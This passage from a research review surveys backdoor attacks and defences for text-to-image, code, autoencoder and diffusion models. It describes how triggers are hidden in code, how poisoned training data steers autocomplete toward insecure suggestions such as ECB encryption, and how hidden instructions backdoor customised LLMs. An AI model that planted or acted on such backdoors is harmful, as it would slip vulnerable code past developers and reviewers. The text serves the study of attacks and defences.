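| DreamBooth | 59.1% | 52.7% | 74.9% |
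| EvilEdit | 49.1% | 63.4% | 74.4% |
| Average | 56.5% | 75.1% | 86.1% |

If half of the test prompts contained a trigger, guessing would score 50%, and T2IShield was only about as accurate as that against every attack except VillanDiffusion. Backdoor Sentinel was the most accurate against every attack, but it got about a quarter of the prompts wrong for DreamBooth and EvilEdit. Its average accuracy on SDXL, a larger model, was 78.5% over four attacks.

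The clean prompts also have to use the user's guidance setting, which controls how strongly the prompt shapes the picture. Detection became much worse when the two settings differed. An attack that the team designed to evade the detector reduced its accuracy but also made the pictures clearly worse.

Once the detector has flagged a prompt, Backdoor Sentinel can also repair the model. A language model writes 100 variants of the prompt, and a second image model that does not react to the trigger generates images from them. The defender then briefly retrains the backdoored model on these images, focusing on the range of steps where the noise jumped. Across four attacks, the average ASR fell from 84.9% to 1.5%.

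The average FID on clean prompts changed little, from 42.9 to 42.4, but it rose by 4 to 8 points for the two BadT2I attacks and EvilEdit, and fell by 20 for DreamBooth, which had already damaged the model's pictures for clean prompts. The repair also can only begin after somebody uses the trigger and the detector catches it.

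## Triggers in code that must still run

A prompt for an image model can contain a stray character or an extra word and still produce a picture. In source code, a small change that a reader would overlook in ordinary prose can make a program fail or give a different result, according to *Security of Language Models for Code*, a review of 68 papers by Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024). In *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*, Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2026) list three requirements for a poisoned program. It must still compile, or a parser will reject it. It must behave as before, or a test may reveal the change. Its trigger must be rare in ordinary code, or harmless programs will set off the backdoor.

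These requirements rule out the tiny numerical changes that hide triggers in images. A pixel can go from 0.40 to 0.46 and look the same, but there is nothing between `<` and `<=`, and swapping one for the other changes the program. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) argues that the usual ways of hiding triggers in text, such as synonyms and look-alike characters, don't work for code either, because they ignore what the program does. Putting a Cyrillic "o" in one mention of a variable would create a second variable.

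An attacker therefore has to write the same program in a different way. This harmless C fragment adds up a list of numbers:

```
int sum = 0;
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) sum += x[i];
```

| Kind of trigger | Change to the fragment |
|---|---|
| Dead code | add the line `int spare = 7;`, which nothing uses |
| Identifier name | rename `sum` to `sum_aux` everywhere |
| Equivalent rewriting | write `i++` as `i = i + 1` |

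All three versions compute the same sum. Each change becomes a trigger only if an attacker pairs it with a target output in the training data.

The requirement that code still run is strictest for models that read code, because the trigger is part of a working program. For models that write code, the trigger can be in a comment or a request, but the generated program has to look right and usually work.

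### Dead code

Models that read code include defect detectors, which label programs as safe or vulnerable; clone detectors, which predict whether two functions do the same thing; summarisers, which describe functions in words; and search models, which rank pieces of code by how well they match a query.

Dead code, which never runs or has no effect, is the closest equivalent to a square pasted onto an image. Yang, Xu and colleagues describe two early versions by Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi. The attacker either inserts the same lines into every poisoned program or uses a set of grammar rules to generate slightly different lines each time. Both versions had an attack success rate close to 100% on models that predict a function's name from its contents.

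*Occlusion-based Detection of Trojan-triggering Inputs in Large Language Models of Code* (Hussain, Rabin and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a defect detector. A C function requests memory without checking whether the request succeeded, which is a potential vulnerability. The backdoored model classified the function as vulnerable, but adding a line that declares an unused variable changed the classification to safe. An attacker could use such a backdoor to get flawed code through an automated review.

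A dead-code trigger is easy for a model to learn but also easy to remove, because standard program analysis finds unreachable branches and unused variables. People also notice it easily, especially when several inserted lines surround a function of one or two lines.

### BadCode: a suffix on a name

Programmers can change identifiers, the names of variables and functions, without affecting what a program does. *Backdooring Neural Code Search* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced BadCode, an attack on code search models that uses this freedom. The attacker wants vulnerable code to rank high whenever a query contains a common word such as "file".

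The attacker contributes training data made up of code paired with descriptions. Where a description contains a chosen word, the attacker adds a short suffix to a name in the code. The description still fits the code, so this is in effect clean-label poisoning. After training, the model ranks any code with the suffix higher, but only when an unsuspecting user searches for the chosen word.

The suffix works best when it is associated with the target word. Sun and colleagues added triggers to code that ranked in the middle of the search results (50%) and measured its new average position. With random suffixes and the target word "file", the position improved only to 45%, and one suffix pushed the code down to 62%. BadCode picks suffixes that often occur in code about the target word but not in code about other common words, and these moved it up to 21%. Random suffixes probably fail because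 the model can already match the code to its description by content, which is the same reason the trigger failed on Turner and colleagues' correctly labelled images.

The paper's main result is that changing one name lifts vulnerable code into the top 11% of results. That is a large jump, but in a list of 1,000 results the top 11% extends to position 110, and few programmers would read that far. The attack is more dangerous when the vulnerable code already ranks well, as in the paper's example, where a vulnerable function moved from thirteenth place to first.

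BadCode's suffixes were much harder to spot than dead code. When Sun and colleagues asked developers to pick out poisoned examples, the developers' F1 score was 0.98 for dead code and 0.43 for the suffixes.

### AFRAIDOOR: a different name in every program

A suffix that appears in hundreds of training examples is still a repeated pattern. AFRAIDOOR, the attack by Yang, Xu and colleagues, instead gives each program its own new variable names. The attacker trains a small surrogate model on clean code and calculates which new name for each variable would push the surrogate furthest towards the target output. Because the surrogate turns each name into a list of numbers, the attacker can use its gradients to make small numerical changes that are impossible in the code itself, then convert the result back into an ordinary name.

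Poisoned programs therefore share a tendency in how their variables are named rather than a particular name. *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) gives the example of renaming a variable from "path" to "data" when the target output concerns data. It also criticises AFRAIDOOR for choosing each name separately, which can miss a better combination.

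In Yang, Xu and colleagues' tests on summarisation and function naming, AFRAIDOOR had an almost perfect attack success rate when no defence was used. Three people who searched for poisoned programs found 4.45% of AFRAIDOOR's after 126 minutes. They found all the programs poisoned with fixed dead code in 44 minutes, and 89% of those with varying dead code in 67 minutes.

Later tests were less favourable to AFRAIDOOR. In *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025), two groups of ten people found 58% and 75% of its poisoned programs. The earlier study used different code and different people, so the names may have been more out of place in the later study. AFRAIDOOR can also need more poisoned data than a fixed trigger. *Defending Code Language Models against Backdoor Attacks with Deceptive Cross-Entropy Loss* (Yang,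 Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested a code-repair model based on CodeBERT, a widely used model of source code. With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, the ASR was 33% for AFRAIDOOR, 47% for dead code and 61% for a fixed function name. At 1%, all three were above 90%.

A defender who doesn't need the original names can replace them all with neutral ones before training. This removes BadCode's suffixes and AFRAIDOOR's names, but also discards information that helps a model understand the code.

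### Rewriting code without changing what it does

Ye and colleagues looked for a trigger that would survive both the removal of dead code and the renaming of variables. Their attack replaces a common coding pattern with a rare equivalent, such as `i++` with `i = i + 1` or a `for` loop with a `while` loop. They catalogued 25 such patterns. A program that parses the code makes the replacement throughout each poisoned example.

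Even a simple rewrite, such as converting a `for` loop to a `while` loop, can break a program. In C, `continue` skips to the next iteration of a loop. A `for` loop still increases its counter, but a carelessly converted `while` loop may skip that step and could then run forever.

The trigger pattern has to be rare in clean code. In a large public collection of C code, Ye and colleagues found `i++` in 21% of examples and `i = i + 1` in 1.7%. When 60% of the clean training examples already contained a trigger pattern, its average attack success rate fell below 50%. Random rotation defeated the 10° tilt trigger for point clouds in the same way.

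A rare pattern does not always work, however. At a poisoning rate of 1%, `i += 1`, which occurs in only 0.4% of the C examples, had an ASR of 99.5% in clone detection but 25% in defect detection. An underscore at the start of names had an ASR of 2% in clone detection and 97% in defect detection. How quickly the error on poisoned examples fell in the first rounds of training was a better predictor than rarity. Over fifteen triggers, its correlation with the final ASR was 0.84 in clone detection and 0.79 in defect detection.

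Ye and colleagues also compared the four kinds of trigger. The table below gives each kind's ASR against a defect detector based on CodeBERT, how often ten language models removed the trigger when asked to rewrite code in a standard style, and the share of poisoned examples that the two groups of people found.

| Trigger | ASR, 1% poisoned | ASR, 5% poisoned | Removed by rewriting | Found by people |
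|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead code | 99.8% | 99.7% | 93–100% | 92% and 100% |
| Suffix on names | 99.7% | 100% | 78–99% | 50% and 67% |
| AFRAIDOOR | 88.4% | 100% | 92–100% | 58% and 75% |
| Equivalent rewriting | 70.5% | 93.2% | 48–77% | 42% and 50% |

Equivalent rewriting was the hardest trigger to remove and to spot, but it needed more poisoned data. The differences in the last column are less certain than in the other columns because people saw only about a dozen poisoned examples of each trigger.

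Rewriting code in an equivalent form adds nothing that a filter could delete, as with WaNet's image warp and the rotation of point clouds, so a defender has to change the style itself. Ye and colleagues used an unusual form of "for" loop as the trigger and poisoned 5% of the data. Converting all such loops to another form cut the attack success rate from 89% to 7%, but imposing an unrelated style rule left it at 89%. Similarly, random rotation about the wrong axis failed to stop the point-cloud attack that used a tilt as its trigger.

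Converting all the code to the trigger's form raised the ASR to 99%. This is hard to explain, because a feature shared by every training example can't help the model predict the label. The attacker can also combine two rare styles. Standardising one of them then weakens the attack but does not always stop it.

Triggers made by rewriting code are less flexible than those in images and point clouds. An attacker can reduce a point cloud's tilt from 10° to 5°, but there is no weaker version of `i = i + 1`. A rewrite also requires the right kind of code, so a function without a loop cannot carry a loop trigger, whereas any image can be warped.

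### Steering a programmer's autocomplete

A code-completion model suggests what a programmer is likely to type next. The programmer writes the input, so the attacker cannot insert a trigger. *You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses triggers that programmers produce themselves, namely the places where they have to make a security decision.

One trigger was the point at which a programmer picks an encryption mode. The target output was ECB, an old mode that encrypts each block of data separately, so identical blocks produce identical output. The other two targets were an outdated version of the protocol that protects web connections and the use of too few rounds of computation when turning a password into an encryption key. Programmers already make all three mistakes, so the suggestions look plausible.

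The team trained two code-completion models on 2,800 popular Python repositories (public collections of a project's files). One was Pythia, which Microsoft had used in its programming tools, and the other was based on GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI. Both are very small by current standards. The attacker was either someone who adds files to a repository or a model publisher who fine-tunes the finished model. The poisoned files had to be valid Python, but they didn't have to work, since nobody runs training data.

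With the data contributor's files in the training set, GPT-2 suggested ECB first in every test file, up from none. It suggested the outdated protocol first in 91% of files, up from 2%, and the weak password setting first in 77%, up from under 1%. Pythia still never suggested ECB first, but it suggested the outdated protocol first in 40% of files. Neither model became less accurate overall.

The attacker can also limit the bad suggestions to one project or developer. Files from the same project often share a copyright notice, an author's name or a reference to the project's own modules. The poisoned examples use the insecure choice in files with these features and the secure choice in files without them. The table shows how often GPT-2's first suggestion was the insecure choice after such an attack.

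| Insecure suggestion | Publisher: chosen projects | Publisher: other files | Contributor: chosen projects | Contributor: other files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECB encryption | 73.6% | 0.3% | 49.5% | 22.0% |
| Outdated protocol | 69.6% | 0.8% | 46.3% | 25.0% |
| Weak password setting | 71.5% | 0.1% | 37.7% | 25.4% |

A model publisher can target the backdoor precisely. For the outdated protocol, the attack made the model less likely than before to give the insecure suggestion outside the chosen projects. A data contributor had much less control over GPT-2, which also gave the insecure suggestion in about a quarter of other files, where someone might notice it. The contributor's attack on Pythia was better targeted, and the model suggested the outdated protocol first in 97% of the chosen projects' files and 12% of others.

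These tests somewhat favoured the attacker. Schuster and colleagues inserted the security decisions into existing files and took the identifying features from the same files that they used for testing. A real attacker would have to hope that future files contain the same features. The experiments also measured what the models suggest, not how often programmers accept those suggestions.

### TrojanPuzzle: insecure code that is never written out

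In Schuster and colleagues' attack, the insecure code appears word for word in the poisoned files, so a defender can search the training data for known insecure patterns and remove the files that contain them.

TrojanPuzzle, an attack by Aghakhani and colleagues, keeps the complete insecure suggestion out of the training data, as *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024) explains. The poisoned examples teach the model to assemble the suggestion by copying one piece from the surrounding text. The victim's own file contains that piece, so the model first produces the full insecure line on the victim's computer.

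This works only if the trigger text and the insecure code share a piece, which rules out many combinations. In a preliminary version, the attackers avoided this problem by placing suitable text in the victim's prompt, which requires much more access. Rubel and colleagues developed a variant without this restriction. They found that most defences offered little protection against attacks of this type. The exception was fine-pruning, which removes inactive parts of a network and retrains the rest.

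### Poisoned instructions

Many coding assistants learn to follow requests through instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of requests and good answers. In *Double Backdoored*, Hossen, Chilukoti and colleagues (2024) poisoned this stage by adding a trigger phrase to some requests and harmful code to the matching answers. The program in each answer still performs the requested task, so a user who checks only the result would see nothing wrong.

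The team tested the attack on three open coding models, CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and StarCoder2. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, or about 81 examples, the ASR was between 76% and 86%. A second version had no trigger phrase. Any request in a certain category triggered it, so ordinary users would set it off themselves, as with the autocomplete attack. With 1% of the data poisoned, or 162 examples, its ASR was between 75% and 86%.

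Yang, Zhou and colleagues found that attack success varied widely between models. They put one rare token in 5% of the descriptions from which models learned to write database programs, and used a security flaw as the target output. The attack success rate was 18% for CodeBERT and 15% for the related GraphCodeBERT, but 90% for CodeGen and 97% for CodeT5. Without the trigger, CodeGen and CodeT5 also wrote programs much closer to the correct ones. A model may therefore need some skill at writing code before it can reliably reproduce the attacker's code.

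An attacker may not need to train a model to plant a backdoor. Some companies let people build a custom assistant by writing instructions for an existing model, which the assistant's users cannot see. In *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) used one language model to write hidden instructions that make another misbehave when a trigger appears. Across four commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3, the ASR reached 94.5% for writing code comments and 88.7% for writing code. These "instruction backdoors" are backdoors only in a looser sense because they do not change the training data or the weights, and deleting the instructions removes them.

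### Choosing which examples to poison

Most attackers in these studies pick their poisoned examples at random. Lee and colleagues showed that a small number is more effective when chosen carefully. Their attacker trains a surrogate model and compares how strongly it favours the target output with the trigger present and with the trigger masked. The attacker keeps the examples with the largest differences, because in those the trigger, rather than something else in the program, is pushing the model towards the target.

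The team tested this on a defect detector, poisoning 0.1% of the training examples (21 of 21,854) with "safe" as the target output. The first two columns of figures are calculated from the differences that Lee and colleagues report.

| Trigger | ASR, no poisoning | ASR, random examples | ASR, chosen examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dead code | 56.7% | 60.6% | 70.7% |
| Varying dead code | 55.8% | 58.2% | 73.9% |

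Even without a backdoor, the detector misclassified more than half of the vulnerable programs as safe. An ASR of 60% therefore means the backdoor had almost no effect, and the chosen examples added 14 to 18 percentage points, not 70. Any ASR for a defect detector needs to be compared with the rate for an unpoisoned model, especially when the poisoning rate is low.

The method worked better with other triggers and tasks. Renaming a function gave an ASR of 92.8% on the defect detector with the same 21 examples, and dead code gave over 90% in clone detection. In code repair, the chosen examples beat random ones in all fifteen comparisons. The main experiments assumed the surrogate had the same design and training data as the victim's model, but using a different design led to a drop of at most three percentage points.

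### Defences that use the structure of code

Hussain and colleagues' defence, OSeqL, removes one line of the input at a time and reruns the model. If removing a line changes the label and shifts the model's score far more than removing any other, that line is probably the trigger. For the code with the unchecked memory request, the score left the normal range only when the unused variable was removed, and stayed below 0.0015 when any other line was removed. A person then checks whether the suspicious line does anything.

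OSeqL resembles the blocking defence for vision transformers and CloudFort, which removes regions from a point cloud. It is simpler to apply because code is already divided into lines. Across five models, OSeqL caught almost all triggered inputs in defect and clone detection, but its average F1 score was only 77.5%, which implies that roughly one alarm in three was false. Hussain and colleagues tested it on dead code that fits on one line. A renamed variable often appears on several lines, so removing one line would leave the trigger in place.

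Yang, Zhou and colleagues try to prevent the model from learning the backdoor at all. Training normally uses cross-entropy loss, which is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the answer in the training data. The loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. Once a model has learned what correct code looks like, it gives a poisoned answer a very low probability, so the loss is very large and pulls the model towards the attacker's example.

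Their replacement, DeCE, mixes the answer from the training data into the model's prediction before calculating the loss. If the two had equal weight, the mixed probability of that answer could never fall below 0.5, so the loss could never exceed 0.69. DeCE relies on the training answers at first and gradually gives more weight to the model's predictions. In the team's tests, it resisted backdoors better than four other training defences and preserved the quality of the generated code. The model may also learn less from correct but unusual examples, because they have a high loss too.

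DeCE relies on the observation that models learn the main patterns in the data first and become sensitive to triggers later. This seems to conflict with the idea that triggers are shortcuts that models learn quickly, and with Ye and colleagues' finding that the best triggers are those learned fastest. These claims can all be true if a trigger is easy to learn but rare. The first pass through the data includes few poisoned examples, so a model may take longer to learn even an easy rule than the patterns in the other 95% or 99% of the data.

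Neither defence helps someone who uses another company's model to write code from a description. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case for Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Flaws in chips are especially serious because nobody can patch them after manufacture. In the experiments, the target output was a small hidden component that copies the circuit's input. This component doesn't affect the circuit's function, so the design still passes every test.

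The defence assumes that attackers put triggers in wording that does not affect what the circuit has to do. A small language model reduces each request to its functional requirements. For example, a request for a "security 8-bit synchronous counter" with clean code becomes a request for an 8-bit synchronous counter. The main model then calculates the probabilities of the next word from both the full request and the reduced one. Generation continues normally unless the two sets of probabilities differ sharply, in which case the defence gives more weight to the reduced request.

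Across three models, the average ASR fell from 89% to 2.2% on one set of tasks and 1.4% on another, and the generated circuits were about as good as before or better. However, all three attacks tested used the kind of trigger that the defence removes: a rare token, a sentence asking for correct code, and the word "security". A trigger made from an unusual combination of real requirements would remain in the reduced request. Yang, Hu and colleagues argue that such triggers are impractical because an attacker cannot predict which requirements users will combine, and because a changed requirement may make the circuit fail its tests. The second reason is weaker, since an attacker could choose a combination that users already request and leave the circuit's function unchanged.

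## Moving a backdoor between classifiers and generators

Most attacks on generators and code models use triggers designed for that kind of model. Two studies test more directly whether a backdoor can move between classifiers and generators. One applies triggers made for point-cloud classifiers to a model that outputs shapes. The other follows a trigger from a diffusion model's pictures into a classifier trained on them.

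### An autoencoder that returns the wrong image

An autoencoder uses one network, the encoder, to compress an input into a short list of numbers called the latent code, and another, the decoder, to rebuild the input from that code. *BAAAN* (Salem, Sautter and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first backdoors in image autoencoders. The attacker controls training and uses a coloured square in the corner of the image as the trigger. Given an image with this trigger, the backdoored autoencoder outputs either one fixed picture or the input with its colours inverted.

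When the target was the fixed picture, the mean squared error between output and target was almost zero on all three datasets. When the target was the inverse, the error on celebrity faces was 0.0036, close to the 0.0031 for rebuilding clean faces. The team also backdoored GANs, an older kind of image generator that turns a list of random numbers into a picture in one step. The trigger was a change to one of those numbers. This was two years before BadDiffusion put a trigger in a diffusion model's starting noise.

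In these results, an autoencoder looks as easy to backdoor as a classifier under conditions that favoured the attacker. Salem and colleagues made a triggered copy of every training image, and their trigger, a bright square in a fixed place, is about the easiest kind to learn.

### The original shape leaks into the output

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Information Blackhole*, tried less obvious triggers on point-cloud autoencoders and poisoned only 10% of the training data. They mainly attacked FoldingNet, which compresses a cloud of 2,048 points into one code and rebuilds it by folding a flat grid into shape. The attacker publishes the model and wants it to rebuild every triggered object as, for example, a computer monitor.

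The team used PointBA's added ball, IRBA's slight bend and a third trigger called iBA. For iBA, the attacker runs the object through a separate autoencoder, and the small errors in the rebuilt shape are the trigger.

In simple poisoning, the attacker pairs each triggered object with the target shape and trains as usual. This worked well with the ball but much less well with the bend, where outputs often resembled the original object. Yang and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of the latent code:

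code of triggered object = target code + offset for the object's class + noise

The offset is what remains of the original geometry. A classifier could retain the same remnant without harming the attack. If a bent chair scores 5 for "monitor" and 4 for "chair", the classifier outputs "monitor" and the "chair" score has no further effect. But a decoder builds its shape from the whole code, so any trace of the chair can change the result.

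Training also strongly pushes an autoencoder to keep that trace. The autoencoder must reproduce the input for 90% of the training examples, and a slightly bent chair has nearly the same geometry as a straight one. When Yang and colleagues plotted the codes, objects with the ball formed a cluster far from the clean objects, while bent objects lay among or near the clean ones.

The team also bent objects by increasing amounts, and the output shifted from the original shape towards the target. This fits their explanation, but bending an object more also strengthens the trigger, so the test doesn't separate the two effects.

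### Blurring the differences between triggered objects

Yang and colleagues argue that forcing the encoder to give every triggered object the target's code would ruin normal reconstruction. An encoder learns to give similar shapes similar codes, so moving a slightly bent chair's code to the monitor's would tend to move a straight chair's code too. The decoder would then rebuild ordinary chairs badly.

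The paper reports no figures for this failure. In the closest experiment, the team fixed the average and spread of the triggered codes in advance, which made the bend attack less accurate than simple poisoning.

Their own method adds a training penalty that applies only to poisoned examples. It subtracts the average triggered code from each triggered code and compares the distribution of the results with Gaussian noise of a similar spread. If chairs form one clump and tables another, the distribution isn't Gaussian, so the penalty pushes the clumps together. The decoder then has less information about the original object. Because the penalty doesn't depend on the average, training can still move the codes as a group to wherever the decoder works best.

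A Gaussian cloud of codes can still retain some of the original geometry. For example, chairs could lie towards one side of the cloud and tables towards the other. The paper's proof excludes this by assuming that each code is Gaussian noise plus a fixed shift for its class.

Yang and colleagues measured success with the Chamfer distance, which averages the distance from each point in one shape to the nearest point in the other, in both directions. The table gives this distance between triggered outputs and the target shape, in thousandths, without and with the penalty.

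| Trigger | ModelNet10 | ModelNet40 | ShapeNetPart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added ball | 1.5 → 1.3 | 1.1 → 0.9 | 1.6 → 1.4 |
| iBA | 2.2 → 1.9 | 1.4 → 1.0 | 4.7 → 2.3 |
| Bend | 4.4 → 3.4 | 5.9 → 5.1 | 22.1 → 13.8 |

For comparison, reconstructed clean objects were a distance of 4.2 to 5.9 from their originals without the penalty. The model therefore produced the target from the ball more accurately than it rebuilt clean objects. The penalty increased the distance for clean objects in seven of the nine cases, by up to 15%, although the paper says it does not degrade clean reconstruction.

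Without the penalty, the distance for the bend trigger was 3 to 14 times that for the ball trigger. Gao and colleagues had found almost no difference in ASR between the two triggers on a point-cloud classifier trained without augmentation. But Yang and colleagues trained with random rotation and jitter, which may explain some of the gap. Testing both triggers on a classifier trained with the same augmentation would show how much.

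The averages also do not show what individual outputs looked like. An average distance of 13.8 could mean that every output was a poor copy of the target, or that some were good copies and others were the original objects. Yang and colleagues do not report an ASR that would distinguish these cases.

The pattern was similar on a second autoencoder, whose decoder is a diffusion model. There the penalty reduced the bend's distance from 10.3 to 8.8, while the ball's distance stayed at 0.93.

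### Wrong labels in a generated training set

Developers increasingly use diffusion models to make training images for classifiers. In *Data-Chain Backdoor*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether a poisoned generator can backdoor those classifiers. The attacker publishes a diffusion model that adds a faint pattern to its pictures of one class, such as golf balls. A user generates pictures by class name and trains a classifier on them. The attacker can later try to trigger the backdoor by giving that classifier an image containing the pattern.

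This generator adds the pattern whenever anyone requests the target class, so strictly speaking it has no backdoor of its own. The pattern becomes a trigger only in the classifier.

With dirty-label poisoning, the generator would have to draw other objects when a user asks for golf balls. Lu and colleagues rule this out without testing it, because the mismatch would be obvious. Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023) had already run such a test in *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls* with BiBadDiff, the attack that did badly in the text-to-image benchmark. They pasted a square on pictures from nine classes, captioned them "garbage truck", fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the poisoned set, and trained a classifier on its output.

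| Poisoning rate | ASR, classifier trained on the poisoned set | ASR, classifier trained on generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 87.1% | 0.7% |
| 2% | 98.2% | 14.5% |
| 5% | 99.4% | 55.6% |

At a poisoning rate of 1%, most of the generated pictures with the square did show garbage trucks, apparently because the generator had learned the square and the wrong objects as separate features of the class. Most of its pictures were therefore correctly labelled, and the classifier could recognise the trucks without using the square.

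At higher poisoning rates, more of the generated pictures showed the wrong content. With 10% of the data poisoned, 54% of the pictures generated for "garbage truck" had the square and showed something other than a garbage truck, which a user would quickly notice. Dirty-label poisoning thus tends to be either ineffective or conspicuous here. It worked better on another dataset, where a blended Hello Kitty trigger still had an ASR of 47.7% at a poisoning rate of 1%.

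### Coarse triggers survive and fine ones fade

Clean-label poisoning avoids the mismatch because a picture of a golf ball with a faint trigger pattern is still correctly labelled "golf ball". Diffusion models learn to reproduce whatever their training pictures have in common, including the pattern. When Pan and colleagues tried correctly labelled poison, the generator never drew the wrong object, but the trigger was more common in its output than in the training data. They considered this too weak to count as an attack on the generator, but Lu and colleagues need only this effect.

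In their main test, Lu and colleagues trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 with the trigger on every image of one class. They then trained a classifier on equal numbers of real and generated images, so about 5% of its data carried the trigger. The table compares this with putting the trigger directly on 5% of the real images. The last column shows both rates when only half of the class was poisoned.

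| Trigger | Directly on real images | Through the diffusion model | Half the class: direct → through the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIG (wave-like stripes) | 96.8% | 99.6% | 91.4% → 76.3% |
| Turner and colleagues' distorted images | 67.3% | 72.2% | 36.2% → 14.1% |
| COMBAT | 97.7% | 75.0% | 93.3% → 63.5% |
| Narcissus | 98.8% | 63.3% | 97.9% → 58.6% |

Stripes passed through the generator intact, but COMBAT and Narcissus, which rely on finer patterns, lost 23 and 36 points. Every trigger worked less well when the attacker poisoned only half of the class, because the generator receives only the class name and so draws the pattern inconsistently. Clean accuracy was at least 94.1% in all these cases, compared with 94.5% when the extra images came from an unpoisoned generator.

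Stable Diffusion was harder to use in this way. Its image autoencoder loses fine detail, and its denoising steps smooth away more. Ordinary fine-tuning on images with the COMBAT trigger gave an attack success rate of only 2.5%. The trigger also appeared in generated images of other classes, so it no longer indicated the label.

After the team adapted the trigger and the training, the attack success rate reached 46.5%, and 63.7% for the stripes. These figures may overstate the attack's effectiveness, because the test triggers were stronger than those in the training images (2.5 times as strong for COMBAT). Two standard defences, fine-pruning and Neural Cleanse, did not stop the backdoors in the resulting classifiers.

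Research on watermarks, hidden signals that mark a picture as generated, supports the explanation that fine detail gets lost. *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models* (2025) reports that existing watermarks for diffusion models did not carry over to new models trained on the marked pictures. Compression erased some watermarks, and adding and removing noise erased others.

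However, the loss is avoidable. A detector for the newer watermark in *SERUM* (2026) recognised 52% to 97% of the images generated by models trained on watermarked images, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

Generated pictures can also weaken a trigger that was not in the generator's training data. When Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added triggers to pictures after generation in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, COMBAT's average ASR over six small datasets fell from 22.7% to 7.9%. They suggest that a clean model recognises the target class more easily in generated pictures, so there is less need to learn the trigger as a shortcut.

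On the team's set of pet photographs, though, the clean model was almost equally confident on real and generated pictures (0.29 and 0.30), and the ASR still fell from 18.1% to 4.4%, so something besides confidence must contribute to the drop. When the team instead built the trigger into the compressed version of the picture during generation, the average ASR was 71.7%.

### Which requests bring out the poison

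A poisoned generator can spread a backdoor only if ordinary requests make it produce poisoned content. In a balanced set of ten classes, one picture in ten belongs to the target class, so the user will collect triggered examples.

The result is very different for language models. In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) generated training text with poisoned models and found poisoned content in less than 0.1% of it. At most 0.24% of the queries in the datasets they examined concerned the poisoned topics. Raising the poisoning rate would not help the attacker, who does not choose the queries. The poison spread when the team hid it inside answers to unrelated questions, so that it appeared without a trigger, like the pattern on the golf balls.

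Like Lu and colleagues, Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues (2026) use one infected diffusion model to backdoor many image classifiers in *Unleashing Stealthy Backdoor Pandemic by Infecting a Single Diffusion Model*. Their experiments combine pictures from Stable Diffusion with 8% of the real training images. But *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) notes that nearly all the evidence on spreading backdoors comes from diffusion models. The results may not hold for flow-based generators, which learn a continuous path from noise to picture.

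### Labels hide partial failures

The results of the point-cloud and diffusion experiments both depend on what information a model preserves. Training rewards an autoencoder for keeping the chair and a diffusion model for keeping the stripes. A classifier needs only enough information to choose a label, so it can discard the chair and can also respond to an imperfect copy of a trigger. Even after the diffusion model had degraded the Narcissus pattern, 63% of triggered images still got the attacker's target label. An autoencoder's output shape can be partly wrong, so it can show traces of the original object that a label would hide.

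This account is plausible, but neither experiment isolates the type of output as the cause. Yang and colleagues trained no classifier for comparison, and Lu and colleagues measured the attack only after it had reached a classifier. The two studies also use different data, triggers and measures of success, so their results can't be combined into a single estimate of how much harder it is to backdoor a model that outputs shapes instead of labels.

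A more direct test would be to build a classifier on the encoder of a poisoned point-cloud autoencoder. Developers often reuse encoders this way, but Yang and colleagues do not establish whether the classifier would inherit the backdoor.

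## Which trigger ideas carried over and which failed

Researchers use "transfer" in three senses, one of which is a classifier inheriting a backdoor from an encoder it reuses. Success in one sense is weak evidence of success in the others.

A trigger idea can be reused with a new kind of input. For example, SRBA shifts LiDAR intensity, an idea Ning and colleagues credit to an image attack that changes the colour of every pixel by the same amount. Only the principle carries over, so the attacker still has to build a new trigger and poison a new model.

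A data contributor who designs a trigger on a surrogate model needs it to work on several architectures. A pasted square works on both convolutional networks and vision transformers. But when Pan and colleagues poisoned 1% of a diffusion model's training data, the square almost never worked on a classifier trained on the diffusion model's pictures.

### Counterparts in each setting

The table shows which trigger ideas have a counterpart in each setting. "None known" marks a gap in the evidence and does not mean that such a trigger is impossible.

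| Setting | Added pattern | Global transformation | Frequency-based signal | Natural or semantic property | Optimised against a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | pasted square | slight warp | change to chosen frequencies | sunglasses, everyday objects | faint pattern tuned on a surrogate |
| Vision transformers | square the size of a patch | slight warp (results conflict) | faint chessboard | none known | square that draws attention |
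| Point-cloud classifiers | ball of points | rotation, bend | change to the graph spectrum | none known | cluster placed using a surrogate |
| LiDAR detectors | painted plate on a car | none known | none known | cargo bag on a roof | cluster shaped to resemble a car |
| Audio models | click, car horn | change of pitch or speed | ultrasonic tone | a person's ordinary voice | none known |
| Diffusion models (noise) | box or picture in the noise | none known | none known | none known | faint pattern tuned on a clean model |
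| Text-to-image models (prompt) | extra character or rare word | none known | none known | ordinary phrase, meaning of the prompt | none known |
| Code models | dead code | equivalent rewriting | none known | security decision, project's own features | new variable names for each program |

The added pattern is the only trigger idea with a counterpart in every row. Some triggers belong in several columns. For example, the attack by Yin and colleagues extracts the features that a preliminary model uses to recognise a class, then hides them in the frequencies of other images.

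### Frequency-based triggers in images

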